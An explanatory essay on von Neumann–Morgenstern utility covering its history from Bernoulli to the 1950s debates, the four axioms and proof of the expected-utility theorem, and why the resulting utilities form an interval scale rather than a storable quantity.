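# Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility: a code for preferences, not a stock to save or spend

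## Preferences, lotteries and scales of measurement

Von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utility represents an agent's preferences as numbers. Each outcome gets a number, and the value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities. The numbers are right if the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern listed a few conditions on preferences, which they called axioms, under which such numbers exist. They published the proof in the second edition three years later. Economists still rely on the result in finance and game theory, and many philosophers treat it as a standard of rational choice.

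An *outcome* is a description of how things turn out that includes everything the agent cares about. "Tea" is enough for someone who cares only about what is in the cup, but if they also care who paid, "tea, at a friend's expense" is closer to complete. Von Neumann and Morgenstern placed all outcomes at one standard moment in the near future so that they could leave out preferences between earlier and later.

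A *lottery* is a list of outcomes with known probabilities that sum to one. A raffle ticket is one example, as is a coin toss that brings tea on heads and milk on tails. Von Neumann and Morgenstern stress that exactly one outcome happens, so one outcome cannot affect the enjoyment of another. Milk may improve tea, but the coin toss never brings both. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also took the probabilities to be long-run frequencies rather than degrees of belief, so that the utility numbers would not rest on a personal estimate.

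A *preference* is an agent's ranking of two options, which may be sure outcomes or lotteries. The agent may strictly prefer one option or be indifferent between them. A function u *represents* a ranking if u(a) is greater than u(b) exactly when the agent prefers a to b, and equal to u(b) exactly when the agent is indifferent. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. The decision theory textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, and that 100, 0 and −8 represent it equally well.

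That changes once gambles come in. Suppose the same person can choose between coffee for certain and an even chance of tea or milk. With utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for tea, coffee and milk, the gamble averages 2, the same as coffee, so the person should be indifferent. With 100, 0 and −8, it averages 46 against coffee's 0, so the person should take the gamble. Both sets of numbers fit the ranking of the drinks, but a VNM utility function must also fit the ranking of the lotteries, and at most one of these sets can.

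The weighted average is called *expected utility*. In *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, Moscati gives the example of a five-euro ticket with one chance in 10,000 of winning a holiday in Greece. If the holiday has a utility of 60,000 and losing five euros has a utility of −7, the ticket's expected utility is 60,000 × 1/10,000 − 7 × 9,999/10,000, or about −1. If keeping the money has a utility of 0, then according to the theory, one should not buy the ticket. What the 60,000 measures is much less clear than the arithmetic, and over two centuries writers on utility gave several incompatible answers.

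### The word "utility" before 1944

Mathematicians averaged the payoffs of gambles before they had a concept of utility. In the seventeenth century, Christiaan Huygens valued a gamble at its expected payoff in money. If one hand hides three shillings and the other seven, the chance to pick a hand is worth five. Moscati recounts how this rule failed for a coin game that Gabriel Cramer described in a letter of 1728. The game pays one écu if tails comes up on the first toss, two if it first comes up on the second, four if on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds half an écu to the expected payoff, so the total is infinite, but no sensible person would pay an infinite price to play. Cramer argued that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it, and suggested the square root of the sum as one possible measure of that value.

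Bernoulli, in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738), turned this into a general theory. He imagined a very poor man with a ticket that will yield either 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal probability. Bernoulli saw nothing foolish in the man's selling it for 9,000, though he thought a rich man would be foolish to refuse to buy at that price. The price of a thing is the same for everyone, he argued, but its utility depends on the circumstances of the person who values it. He supposed that a small gain brings utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. On this rule a man with 100 ducats who stakes 50 of them at even odds holds a position worth √(50 × 150), a little under 87 ducats. He has given up more than 13 by entering a perfectly fair game. A man with 200 ducats gives up only about six by staking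 the same sum. ("Utility" is the word of Bernoulli's English translator of 1954. The Latin has *emolumentum*.)

Bentham used "utility" in a different sense. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he defined it as the property in any object "whereby it tends to produce benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness". On this definition, utility belongs to the object and pleasure is what the object brings about, so the common claim that Bentham used the word for pleasure is only nearly right. He came to regret the word, complaining in a later note that "utility" does not point to pleasure and pain as clearly as "happiness" does, and that this had put people off his principle.

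According to Broome (1999), in *Utility*, William Stanley Jevons brought Bentham's definition into economics in the 1870s. Economists after Jevons gradually stopped using "utility" for the tendency to produce good and used it for the good produced, until a person's "utility" meant how well off that person was. Broome thinks this was a bad change, and in *Lessons from economics* advises moral philosophers not to copy it, arguing that "good" and "wellbeing" already express that meaning and that the borrowed word leads to mistakes. The advice matters for VNM utility because a reader who takes "utility" to mean how well off someone is will mistake a theorem about choices for a theorem about welfare.

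Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto argued that people's choices reveal a scale of preferences but not any particular quantity of utility behind it. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*, illustrated this with numbers. Five positions, each preferred to the one before, can be numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, and no observable behaviour can show that one series is better than the other. The view that only the order of the numbers means anything is called ordinalism. Pareto may not have held it consistently. Hicks conceded that Pareto had built much of his theory before he recognised the point, and *A Note on Pareto's “Sunto”* (2005) describes a literature on whether Pareto was an inconsistent ordinalist, a believer in measurable utility, or confused.

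Ordinalism undermined Bernoulli's rule. If the utilities 1, 2, 3 represent preferences no better than 1, 4, 9, then their average depends on an arbitrary choice of labels, and so does any advice based on it. Moscati reports that expected utility had few supporters left among economists by the early 1940s. Hicks had named the theory of risk as one of the fields where the new "logic of choice" would matter most, but it was through that theory that cardinal utility returned to economics.

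The philosopher Frank Ramsey noticed in 1926 that choices made under uncertainty reveal more than the order of a person's preferences. Von Neumann later rediscovered the idea in a simpler form. The person in the earlier example, who likes tea best and milk least, might prefer either coffee for certain or an even chance of tea or milk. Her ranking of the three drinks does not determine which, so her choice provides new information. If she takes the coffee, von Neumann and Morgenstern count her preference for coffee over milk as larger than her preference for tea over coffee. She only has to choose between two options, one of them a gamble, and never has to judge the size of a preference. By their own account, they more or less defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". They thus reversed the approach of Bernoulli, who had started from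 the worth of money to its owner and worked out which gambles to accept, by starting from choices between gambles and deriving a number from them.

### Places, degrees and kilograms

The kind of scale a utility number belongs to determines whether it can be doubled, added to others or compared with them. Every measurement involves some convention. The same pencil is 19 centimetres or 7.48 inches long, so, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* observes, it is nonsense to ask whether the length itself is a whole number. We can ask whether the pencil is longer than a hand, because the answer is the same in either unit. A statement about a measurement is meaningful if its truth does not depend on which acceptable set of numbers is used.

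Finishing places in a race form an *ordinal scale*, which records only order. The runner in second place may finish a hundredth of a second after the winner and a minute before the runner in third. Relabelling the first three places 1, 4 and 9 would lose no information, because any labels that keep the order will do.

Celsius is an *interval scale*. Its zero, the freezing point of water, and the size of its degree are conventions, but once both are fixed, every other temperature has its number. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32. This is a *positive affine transformation*, which replaces x with ax + b, where a is greater than zero. (Von Neumann and Morgenstern call it "linear".) Under this conversion, 10 °C is 50 °F and 20 °C is 68 °F. The second number is twice the first in Celsius but only 1.36 times the first in Fahrenheit, so the "twice" in "twice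 as hot" depends on the choice of scale.

Comparisons between differences do survive the change. The step from 20 to 40 °C is twice the step from 10 to 20, and in Fahrenheit, where the steps are 36 and 18 degrees, it is still twice. Averages survive as well. Halfway between 10 and 20 °C is 15 °C, which is 59 °F, and 59 is halfway between 50 and 68. Sums do not survive: 10 and 20 make 30, and 30 °C is 86 °F, but 50 and 68 make 118. A line of algebra shows why. For weights p and 1 − p,

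p(ax + b) + (1 − p)(ay + b) = a[px + (1 − p)y] + b,

so that converting and then averaging gives the same result as averaging and then converting. Adding x and y after conversion gives a(x + y) + 2b, with one b too many.

Kilograms differ from degrees in two ways that are easy to confuse. First, mass has a natural zero. Only the unit is a convention, so an object that is twice as heavy as another in kilograms is also twice as heavy in pounds. Measurement theorists call this a *ratio scale*. Second, mass is an *extensive quantity*, which means that when we physically combine objects, their masses add. Two one-kilogram bags of flour have a combined mass of two kilograms.

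Temperature has a natural zero on the Kelvin scale, but temperatures still do not add when substances are mixed. Because the scale starts at absolute zero, water at 20 °C (about 293 K) can be called about 3.5 per cent hotter than water at 10 °C (about 283 K). But pouring together two cups of water at 20 °C gives twice as much water at the same temperature, whether it is measured in Celsius or Kelvin. This is because the temperature of a mixture is an average of the temperatures that went into it. Equal cups at 10 °C and 20 °C give a mixture at about 15 °C, by the same arithmetic that gives the expected utility of an even gamble.

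### The comparison with heat

Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered critics who thought utility too vague for mathematics by pointing to the history of heat. The study of heat had also begun with only a feeling that one body is warmer than another, and no way to say by how much. In their view, the prospects for measurement were worse there than in the economics of their own day, which at least had exact prices and rates of interest. Precise measures of heat came out of the mathematical theory. So utility may yet be measured as a number, even if at present it looks like a mere ranking.

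Temperature became exact in stages. When people knew only "warmer", any numbers that rose with warmth would serve. Work with gas thermometers then narrowed the choice until only the zero and the unit were arbitrary, and thermodynamics later fixed the zero. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought that utility was still at the first stage, where Pareto had left it, and that going further required some observable operation besides preference. Pareto had pointed out that it would be enough to know when two differences in utility are equal, but von Neumann and Morgenstern saw no reproducible way to observe that. They proposed instead combining two prospects with probabilities α and 1 − α, which they likened to finding the centre of gravity of two positions. This is a form of averaging, unlike the addition of weights on a scale.

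The success of thermometers is not evidence about preferences, so the comparison with heat would be a weak argument that utility *must* turn out to be numerical. Von Neumann and Morgenstern claim less than that, and add that nobody can foretell what form such a theory of utility will take. They also point out that heat turned out to need two numbers: a quantity of heat, which is additive and linked to mechanical energy, and a temperature, which is not additive in any immediate sense. The comparison therefore does not justify treating utility as a substance that agents possess in amounts. It leaves open whether utility is more like a quantity of heat or a temperature.

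The book does not make this easy to see. Outside the pages on measurement, it assumes, as an acknowledged simplification, that everyone wants money, which is divisible and freely transferable, and it treats money as identical with whatever utility each person wants. Money is a resource that people hold in amounts and can store, spend or give away. A number inferred from choices between gambles can't necessarily be treated the same way. What kind of scale is VNM utility measured on, and what operations does that scale allow?

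## How the theorem turns preferences into numbers

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms, the agent has a VNM utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. VNM utility therefore has an interval scale, like Celsius.

The four axioms below are a version that N. E. Jensen published in 1967. *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory*, an online guide from HET Website, a site on the history of economic thought, sets them out with a full proof. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's own list looks different and does not include the most important of these axioms.

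### Four axioms

The axioms cover lotteries whose prizes are tickets for other lotteries. If L and M are lotteries, pL + (1 − p)M means playing L with probability p and M otherwise. The agents in this theory treat this as a single lottery over the final outcomes. In an example from HET Website, a fair coin decides which of two tickets a person gets. The first ticket pays 0, 1 or 2 with chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second pays 2 or 3 with chances of 0.6 and 0.4. The overall chance of getting 2 is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.4. By the same method, the chances of getting 0, 1 and 3 are 0.25, 0.15 and 0.2.

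In symbols, L ≻ M means the agent strictly prefers L to M, L ~ M means the agent is indifferent between them, and L ≽ M means the agent finds L at least as good as M.

*Completeness* means that the agent can compare any two lotteries, so L ≽ M, M ≽ L, or both. Someone who can rank every drink on a menu, and every gamble between drinks, satisfies it even if the ranking contains many ties. Having no ranking between two options violates it. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, imagines a person facing two complicated lotteries. One gives a 10% chance of $50, a 45% chance of $80 and a 45% chance of $100, and the other gives a 2% chance of nothing, a 45% chance of $80 and a 53% chance of $100. The person may have no clear preference here, which is different from having compared the two and found them equally good.

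*Transitivity* means that if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N. A person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk satisfies it by preferring tea to milk. Indifference makes the axiom easier to break. Fishburn thinks a person could quite possibly be indifferent between $35 and a coin toss for $100 or nothing, and between that coin toss and $36. By transitivity the person would then have to be indifferent between $35 and $36, but anyone would rather have $36. A person can have these preferences without being confused, because a one-dollar difference is hard to notice when comparing either amount with a coin toss for $100.

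*Continuity* concerns three lotteries with L ≻ M ≻ N. There must be probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that

pL + (1 − p)N ≻ M ≻ qL + (1 − q)N.

In words, a small enough risk of the worst option does not spoil the best one, and a small enough chance of the best one does not make up for the worst. The tea drinker satisfies this if she would accept a 1% risk of milk to get tea instead of coffee, but would not give up her coffee for a 1% chance of tea and a 99% chance of milk. Fishburn's example of breaking it has higher stakes. A person can take $1, or can take $2 on the condition that they will be executed if a penny comes up heads on every one of n tosses. Someone who takes the $1 no matter how large n is breaks continuity. With 100 tosses, the chance of execution is already less than one in a billion billion billion. Defenders of the axiom point out that people cross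 streets and drive cars for modest benefits. (An agent who does break it may need a list of numbers for each outcome, in order of priority, instead of a single number.)

*Independence* means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change their order. For any N and any p greater than 0,

L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.

In the usual argument for the independence axiom, the gamble has two stages. First, a coin is tossed that lands heads with probability p. On heads, the agent plays the lottery they chose, L or M. On tails, they get N either way, so their choice matters only on heads, where they prefer L to M.

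The independence axiom concerns prizes of which a person receives only one, so it does not matter whether they would go well together. In HET Website's *The Early Debates*, one travel agency gives away a ticket to Paris and another a ticket to London, and a customer prefers Paris. Now suppose each agency has a 20% chance of handing out vouchers for London theatres instead of its usual prize. Nobody gets both the vouchers and a trip, so the vouchers do not make the London trip more attractive, and a customer who stays with the Paris agency satisfies independence. Suppose instead that the 20% prize is a free viewing of a film set in Paris. A customer who has just missed a trip to Paris may be disappointed while watching it, and she may choose the London agency to avoid this. She then violates independence if watching the film counts as the same outcome in both cases. If her disappointment is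 part of the outcome, the agencies no longer offer the same 20% prize and the axiom does not apply.

Independence can also help an agent form preferences. Fishburn's undecided person may be quite sure that they prefer an 80% chance of $100 to a certain $50. The first of the two complicated lotteries gives a 10% chance of getting the $50, and the second gives a 10% chance of getting the gamble instead. The other 90% of each lottery is an even chance of $80 or $100, so by independence the person should choose the second. Critics have attacked independence more than the other axioms, both as a description of people's preferences and as a standard for them.

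### The theorem and its proof

Write L(x) for the probability that lottery L gives outcome x. If an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms, there is a function u on outcomes such that

L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(x)u(x) ≥ Σ M(x)u(x),

where Σ means adding up over all the outcomes. The converse also holds: if there is such a function, the preferences satisfy the axioms. A second function v represents the same preferences in this way exactly when v = au + b for some numbers a and b, with a greater than zero.

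The converse is easier to prove. Suppose an agent ranks lotteries by their average utility. These averages are ordinary numbers, so any two can be compared and their order is transitive, which gives completeness and transitivity. As p rises from 0 to 1, the average of pL + (1 − p)N moves smoothly from N's average to L's, and so passes from below to above any value in between, which gives continuity. Mixing L and M with N multiplies both of their averages by p and then adds the same amount to each, so the larger one stays larger, and independence holds. An agent who breaks even one of the axioms therefore has no VNM utility function.

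For the other half, suppose first that there are only finitely many outcomes. The proof is then a procedure for measuring utility. We can try it on figures from Fishburn's example of a building contractor deciding how much to bid for a job. Take four possible results: a loss of $10,000 (W, the worst), a profit of $100,000 (B, the best), a profit of $50,000 (C), and a profit of $10,000 (D).

Completeness and transitivity ensure that a finite list of outcomes has a worst member, W, and a best member, B. The procedure assigns 0 to W and 1 to B. (If the agent is indifferent between W and B, every outcome can have the same number and there is nothing to prove.) Every other outcome gets its number from a comparison with tickets that pay B with some chance and W otherwise. An 80% ticket, for example, pays B with a chance of 80%.

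The agent always prefers the ticket with the higher chance of B. This depends on independence, as a comparison of an 80% ticket with a 50% ticket shows. The agent prefers the 80% ticket to W, because it replaces W with B in 80% of cases and changes nothing in the rest. The 50% ticket is equivalent to a 62.5% chance of holding the 80% ticket, and otherwise W, since 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. Holding the 80% ticket outright gives the agent the same thing in 62.5% of cases and something better than W in the rest, so by independence the agent prefers it to the 50% ticket.

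The next step is to find the ticket that is exactly as good as C. The contractor will prefer C to a ticket with a tiny chance of B, but if the ticket is nearly certain to pay B, he will prefer the ticket. By completeness, he can compare C with the ticket at every chance in between, and because higher chances are always better, his preference switches only once. By continuity, he must be indifferent at the switching point, and only there. If he still preferred C at that point, he would also prefer it to a ticket with a slightly higher chance of B, so the switch would come later. If he already preferred the ticket, the switch would have come earlier. For Fishburn's contractor, the switch comes at 80% for C and 50% for D. These chances are the utilities, so u(C) = 0.8 and u(D) = 0.5.

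The third step is to substitute the tickets into a lottery. Suppose someone offers the contractor a 60% chance of C, and otherwise W. By independence, he can replace C with the 80% ticket without making the lottery better or worse. He now has a 60% chance of an 80% chance of B, which is a 48% ticket. A lottery with more outcomes takes more replacements, and by transitivity he is indifferent between the original lottery and the final ticket. The chance of B on that ticket is Σ L(x)u(x), the lottery's expected utility. The theory averages utilities because this is the ordinary rule for finding the overall chance of winning a prize in two stages.

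To the contractor, the offered lottery is as good as a 48% ticket, and D is as good as a 50% ticket. Since he prefers a higher chance of B, transitivity implies that he prefers D to the lottery. He would take a certain profit of $10,000 over a gamble worth $26,000 on average.

Fishburn uses the contractor's utilities to recommend a bid. The job will cost $200,000 to complete. Work is scarce, so the contractor is indifferent between losing $10,000 on the job and not getting it, and both outcomes have a utility of 0. A higher bid brings more profit but is less likely to win. The expected utility of each bid is the utility of its profit multiplied by its chance of winning, and it is highest for a bid of about $206,000.

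Any two outcomes can be set at 0 and 1, as long as the agent prefers one to the other, so the proof does not require a best and a worst outcome. Suppose W is 0 and B is 1, and the contractor is indifferent between B and a gamble with a 50% chance of a better outcome E and a 50% chance of W. Then u(E) is 2, because half of 2 is 1. If he is indifferent between W and a gamble with an 80% chance of B and a 20% chance of an outcome F that is worse than W, then u(F) is −4, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0. HET Website's proof extends the scale outwards in this way and shows that numbers from overlapping ranges agree.

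### Rescaling and squaring the utilities

The same measurements show why only positive affine transformations are harmless. Suppose that v is another function whose averages rank the contractor's lotteries correctly. He is indifferent between C and the 80% ticket, so v(C) must equal 0.8v(B) + 0.2v(W). Rearranged, this is

(v(C) − v(W)) / (v(B) − v(W)) = 0.8.

In any acceptable set of numbers, C's value is therefore 80% of the way from W's to B's. We can choose any v(W) and any larger v(B), and these two choices determine every other value. This gives v = au + b, where a = v(B) − v(W) and b = v(W).

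The table applies two changes to the contractor's utilities. Multiplying by 100 and adding 32 is a positive affine transformation, but squaring is not.

| | u | 100u + 32 | u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| D | 0.5 | 82 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.8 | 112 | 0.64 |
| B | 1 | 132 | 1 |
| 60% chance of C, otherwise W | 0.48 | 80 | 0.384 |

In the second column the gamble scores 80 and D scores 82, so the contractor still prefers D. In the third column the gamble scores 0.384 and D only 0.25, which reverses the preference. Squaring keeps the four outcomes in the same order, so an ordinalist who considered only sure outcomes would see no difference between the first and third columns. But the squared numbers represent a contractor with different preferences, who finds C as good as a 64% ticket and D as good as a 25% ticket.

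It matters whether the squaring happens before or after the averaging. HET Website points out that squaring a lottery's expected utility, after taking the average, leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged. Here the gamble would score 0.48², or about 0.23, and D would score 0.25, so D stays ahead. If the scores only have to rank whole lotteries, they are ordinal, and any transformation that keeps their order will work. If each lottery's score must also be the average of its outcomes' scores, only positive affine transformations will work. William Baumol called the result a "cardinal utility which is ordinal".

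### The missing axiom

The first edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* discussed the axioms mainly in words and promised a proof in a journal. Von Neumann and Morgenstern found it more convenient to print the proof as an appendix to the second edition in 1947. Readers then noticed that the axioms did not include independence, even though an agent must satisfy it to maximize expected utility.

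In *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, Fishburn and Wakker reconstruct what happened next from papers, letters and conversations. The economist Jacob Marschak and the mathematician John Nash published the first explicit statements of the axiom in the same 1950 issue of *Econometrica*, though neither claimed to have invented it. That year, the economist Paul Samuelson and the statistician Leonard Savage debated the axiom by letter. Savage had claimed in a paper with Milton Friedman that a weaker condition was enough, and Samuelson convinced him that it was not. Savage persuaded Samuelson that rational agents ought to satisfy independence. Samuelson later found an argument he liked better, after "much brooding over the magic words 'mutually-exclusive'". Von Neumann and Morgenstern had stressed the same point, that a lottery's outcomes never occur together.

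Edmond Malinvaud's *Note on von Neumann-Morgenstern's Strong Independence Axiom* (1952) explained where the proof assumed the axiom. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had applied probabilities to "utilities" rather than to lotteries. At that stage of their argument, a utility was in effect a class of lotteries among which the agent is indifferent, such as the class that contains both C and the 80% ticket, and not yet a number. A "60% chance of this class" has a definite meaning only if the agent doesn't care which member of the class the 60% chance is of. That assumption is a form of independence, so the proof was correct but relied on an unstated axiom. Norman Dalkey had made the same point in 1949, but it received little notice. In the preface to their third edition, von Neumann and Morgenstern said that their choice of operations already covered what they called the "Samuelson-Malinvaud 'independence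 axiom'".

Fishburn and Wakker compare the hidden assumption with one that people make when they add masses, that replacing one of two objects with another of equal mass leaves the total unchanged. Experience has established this beyond dispute. The corresponding claim about lotteries has no such support, and studies show that people often violate it when they choose between gambles. That is a reason to state independence explicitly as an axiom, so that readers can decide whether to accept it.

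In *An Axiomatic Approach to Measurable Utility* (1953), the mathematicians Israel Herstein and John Milnor generalized the theorem by replacing the set of lotteries with a *mixture set*. In a mixture set, any two members x and y can be combined with a weight α to give another member, αx + (1 − α)y. Three rules apply: giving x all the weight yields x, the order in which x and y are named makes no difference, and the weights in nested mixtures multiply as probabilities do in compound lotteries. *A note on mixture sets in decision theory* (Mongin, 2001) describes a mixture set as the abstract form of a set of lotteries.

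Herstein and Milnor needed only three axioms, which Qin and Shubik (2015) restate. The first combines completeness and transitivity. The second is continuity, which requires that the weights at which a mixture of x and y is at least as good as z form a closed set, one that includes its boundary points, and that the weights at which z is at least as good as the mixture do too. The third is independence for even mixtures alone, so if x and z are equally good, half x and half y must be as good as half z and half y. From these axioms they derived a utility function that gives a mixture the weighted average of its components' utilities and is unique up to a positive affine transformation. Earlier proofs also assumed something about which lotteries are close to one another. As Denti (2015) explains in *Expected Utility*, Herstein and Milnor wanted to avoid such assumptions, and their continuity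 axiom requires only a notion of closeness between weights. Their version also allows infinitely many sure outcomes.

Baskets of goods also form a mixture set, even though no chance is involved, because half of one basket and half of another make a third. The theorem applies to baskets too, but few shoppers would satisfy its axioms. A person may be indifferent between two left shoes and two right shoes, but half of each makes a pair, which is much better than either. An even gamble between the two never produces a pair. Independence is therefore much easier to accept for lotteries than for baskets.

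### What the theorem takes as given

The theory takes the probabilities as given, and the agent cannot choose or influence them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took them to be frequencies. Fishburn interprets them as a person's degrees of confidence, and his proof works equally well because it uses only the arithmetic of probabilities. In 1954, Savage instead derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences. Moscati credits the original theory and Savage's extension with making expected utility the dominant economic model of individual choice.

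The agent must also not care about the randomizing device. Multiplying out compound lotteries treats a two-stage gamble as identical to a one-stage gamble with the same final chances. Fishburn concedes that the two are "not psychologically identical", since a person might find the longer version more exciting. Someone who plays roulette for the thrill of watching the wheel has a preference that the axioms do not allow, unless the thrill is part of the outcome. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that "a specific utility of gambling" could not be formulated without contradiction at this level of the theory.

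Finally, the theorem assumes that the contractor already ranks every possible lottery over his outcomes, including ones that nobody will ever offer him. Fishburn assumes this much because it makes the mathematics convenient and because the simple lotteries that are best for measuring utility may not match any option the agent really faces. Since the theorem starts from preferences, it gives no guidance on what to want. A contractor who prized large losses above all else could satisfy all four axioms.

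The theorem also does not imply that the agent calculates anything. Fishburn's contractor only has to say which of two prospects he prefers, and an analyst turns his answers into 0.8 and 0.5. He may choose by habit or on a relative's advice, but if his choices satisfy the axioms, he chooses *as if* he were maximizing expected utility.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern expected readers to doubt that so much could follow from so little, and asked, "Have we not shown too much?" They answered that they had "practically defined" utility so as to make averaging legitimate. Bernoulli's measure of what money is worth to its owner leaves open why a sensible person should maximize the average instead of playing safe. That question does not arise for the contractor's utilities of 0.8 and 0.5, because his wish to play safe helped to produce them. If he were bolder, he would give up C for a less than 80% chance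 of B, and u(C) would be lower.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that, for an agent who satisfies the axioms, the numbers found by comparing a few outcomes with tickets also rank every other lottery correctly. This doesn't follow from the definition alone, because the same procedure can assign numbers to many agents who break the axioms. Suppose another contractor also finds C as good as the 80% ticket and D as good as the 50% ticket, but prefers a 60% chance of C, and otherwise W, to D. The procedure gives him the same four numbers, but their averages rank D above the gamble he prefers.

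## What the numbers say, and what they leave out

The zero and unit of a VNM utility function are arbitrary, so a statement about utilities describes the agent only if it stays true under every positive affine transformation.

Suppose a person's utilities for tea, coffee and milk are 10, 5 and 2.5. On the scale 2u + 10 they are 30, 20 and 15.

| Statement | 10, 5, 2.5 | 30, 20, 15 |
|---|---|---|
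| Tea has a higher utility than coffee | true | true |
| Tea has a utility of 10 | true | false |
| Tea has twice the utility of coffee | true | false (1.5 times) |
| The step from coffee to tea is twice the step from milk to coffee | true (5 and 2.5) | true (10 and 5) |

A single change of scale can refute a statement, but to establish one we have to consider every change from u to au + b, where a is greater than zero. All of these changes keep the order of the drinks because a is positive. They also keep the ratio between two differences in utility, because b cancels when we subtract one utility from another and a cancels when we divide one difference by another.

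"Tea has a higher utility than coffee" means that the person prefers tea. The statement about steps also translates into preferences. If u(tea) − u(coffee) is twice u(coffee) − u(milk), then rearranging gives

u(coffee) = ⅓u(tea) + ⅔u(milk).

So the person is indifferent between coffee for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of tea and a two-in-three chance of milk. Comparisons between steps with no outcome in common also translate into preferences between gambles. The step from x up to w is larger than the step from z up to y exactly when the person prefers an even chance of w or z to an even chance of x or y.

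"Twice the utility" can mean something if we specify what zero stands for. Shubik (1966), in *Measurable, Transferable, Comparable Utility and Money*, imagines a person who likes bundles of two goods. One unit of each is exactly as good to this person as a 1/9 chance of three units of each and otherwise nothing. Two units of each are as good as a 4/9 chance of the same prize. If having nothing counts as 0, utilities of 1, 4 and 9 fit these choices, and two of each has four times the utility of one of each. If having nothing counts as 9, the utilities are 10, 13 and 18, and two of each has only 1.3 times the utility of one of each. On both scales, the step from nothing to two of each is four times the step from nothing to one of each, so one of each is as good as a 1/4 chance of two of each and otherwise nothing.

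Even the statement about steps relies on the convention of scoring a gamble by averaging. In *Choice-based cardinal utility*, Baccelli and Mongin (2016) call VNM utility *relatively cardinal* because its values are fixed, apart from the choice of zero and unit, only under that convention. Suppose we label tea, coffee and milk 16, 4 and 2, and score gambles by the geometric mean instead. A gamble with one chance in three of tea, and otherwise milk, then scores the cube root of 16 × 2 × 2, which is 4, the same as coffee. These labels and this rule rank every lottery over the three drinks just as 10, 5 and 2.5 do with the ordinary average. But the step from coffee to tea is now six times the step from milk to coffee, rather than twice, though the person's preferences haven't changed. "Twice" was a convenient way to describe which gambles this person accepts, and we would need further evidence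 to read it as the size of a feeling.

### Reluctance to gamble

Economists call a person *risk averse* if they would rather have a gamble's average payout for certain than take the gamble. For someone who satisfies the VNM axioms, this means that the utility of money is *concave*: its graph bends downwards, so a straight line between two points on the curve lies below it. For example, the utility of Fishburn's contractor rises by 0.25 for each extra $10,000 between a loss of $10,000 and a profit of $10,000, by 0.075 for each $10,000 from there to $50,000, and by only 0.04 for each $10,000 from $50,000 to $100,000.

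The contractor's utilities come entirely from his choices between sure profits and tickets, so they can't establish that he gets less and less pleasure from each extra dollar. Bernoulli explained caution that way, and his explanation may be true of this contractor. But a man who enjoyed his hundred-thousandth dollar as much as his first, and who hated to leave things to chance, could have made the same choices and would then have the same utilities.

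The usual measure of risk aversion, which John Pratt and Kenneth Arrow developed, is

r(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x),

where u′ is the slope of the utility curve at an amount of money x, and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Dividing by the slope makes the measure pass the test for meaning. Adding b to every utility leaves the slope unchanged, and multiplying by a changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally. For Bernoulli's logarithm, r(x) is 1/x, so a man with 200 ducats is half as averse to small gambles as a man with 100. The measure describes how he gambles, whatever his reasons.

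In 1948, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage used this freedom to explain why the same people buy insurance, which suggests risk aversion, and lottery tickets, which suggests the opposite. They proposed a utility curve for money that is concave in some stretches and bends upwards in another. As Shubik notes, they explained the bends by changes in social status. A prize that lifts someone into a higher class might make an unfavorable bet worth taking. This explanation is a psychological hypothesis that could be false even if the curve, which summarizes choices, fitted every one of them.

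### The dispute of the 1950s

Economists who had learned from Pareto and Hicks that only the order of utilities matters were puzzled by a utility function in which the differences between utilities were also meaningful. Some thought von Neumann and Morgenstern had brought back the measurable satisfaction of the nineteenth century. Others thought the two had invented a new cardinal utility, and others that their utility was ordinal after all. According to Baccelli and Mongin, much of the disagreement arose because the participants did not distinguish a function that is cardinal within the expected-utility format from one that is cardinal without qualification.

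Daniel Ellsberg published *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"* in 1954. Moscati and Zappia (2024), in *Between Worlds*, credit him with first clarifying the peculiar sense in which von Neumann and Morgenstern had used the utility function. Older economists had assumed that people can compare satisfactions directly, while von Neumann and Morgenstern needed only choices between gambles. Two procedures can each produce an interval scale for the same outcomes without the scales matching, and Ellsberg saw no reason to expect these two to match.

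Baumol reached a similar conclusion in 1958. In a passage quoted by the economics website Econlib, he promised to show that the index is "just an ordinal measure" in the neoclassical sense. This doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorem, because Baumol was concerned with what the numbers are used for. We use them to predict which of two lotteries a person will rank higher, and ordinalists claimed to observe only rankings.

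Some writers who accepted expected utility sharply dismissed cardinal utility under certainty. The economist John Quiggin recalls that Savage warned in 1954 against confusing VNM utility with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations", and that Arrow had called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". The French economist Maurice Allais, the theory's most prominent critic, disagreed. He thought that a proper account of risky choice needs both a cardinal utility of wealth under certainty and a separate description of the person's attitude to uncertainty.

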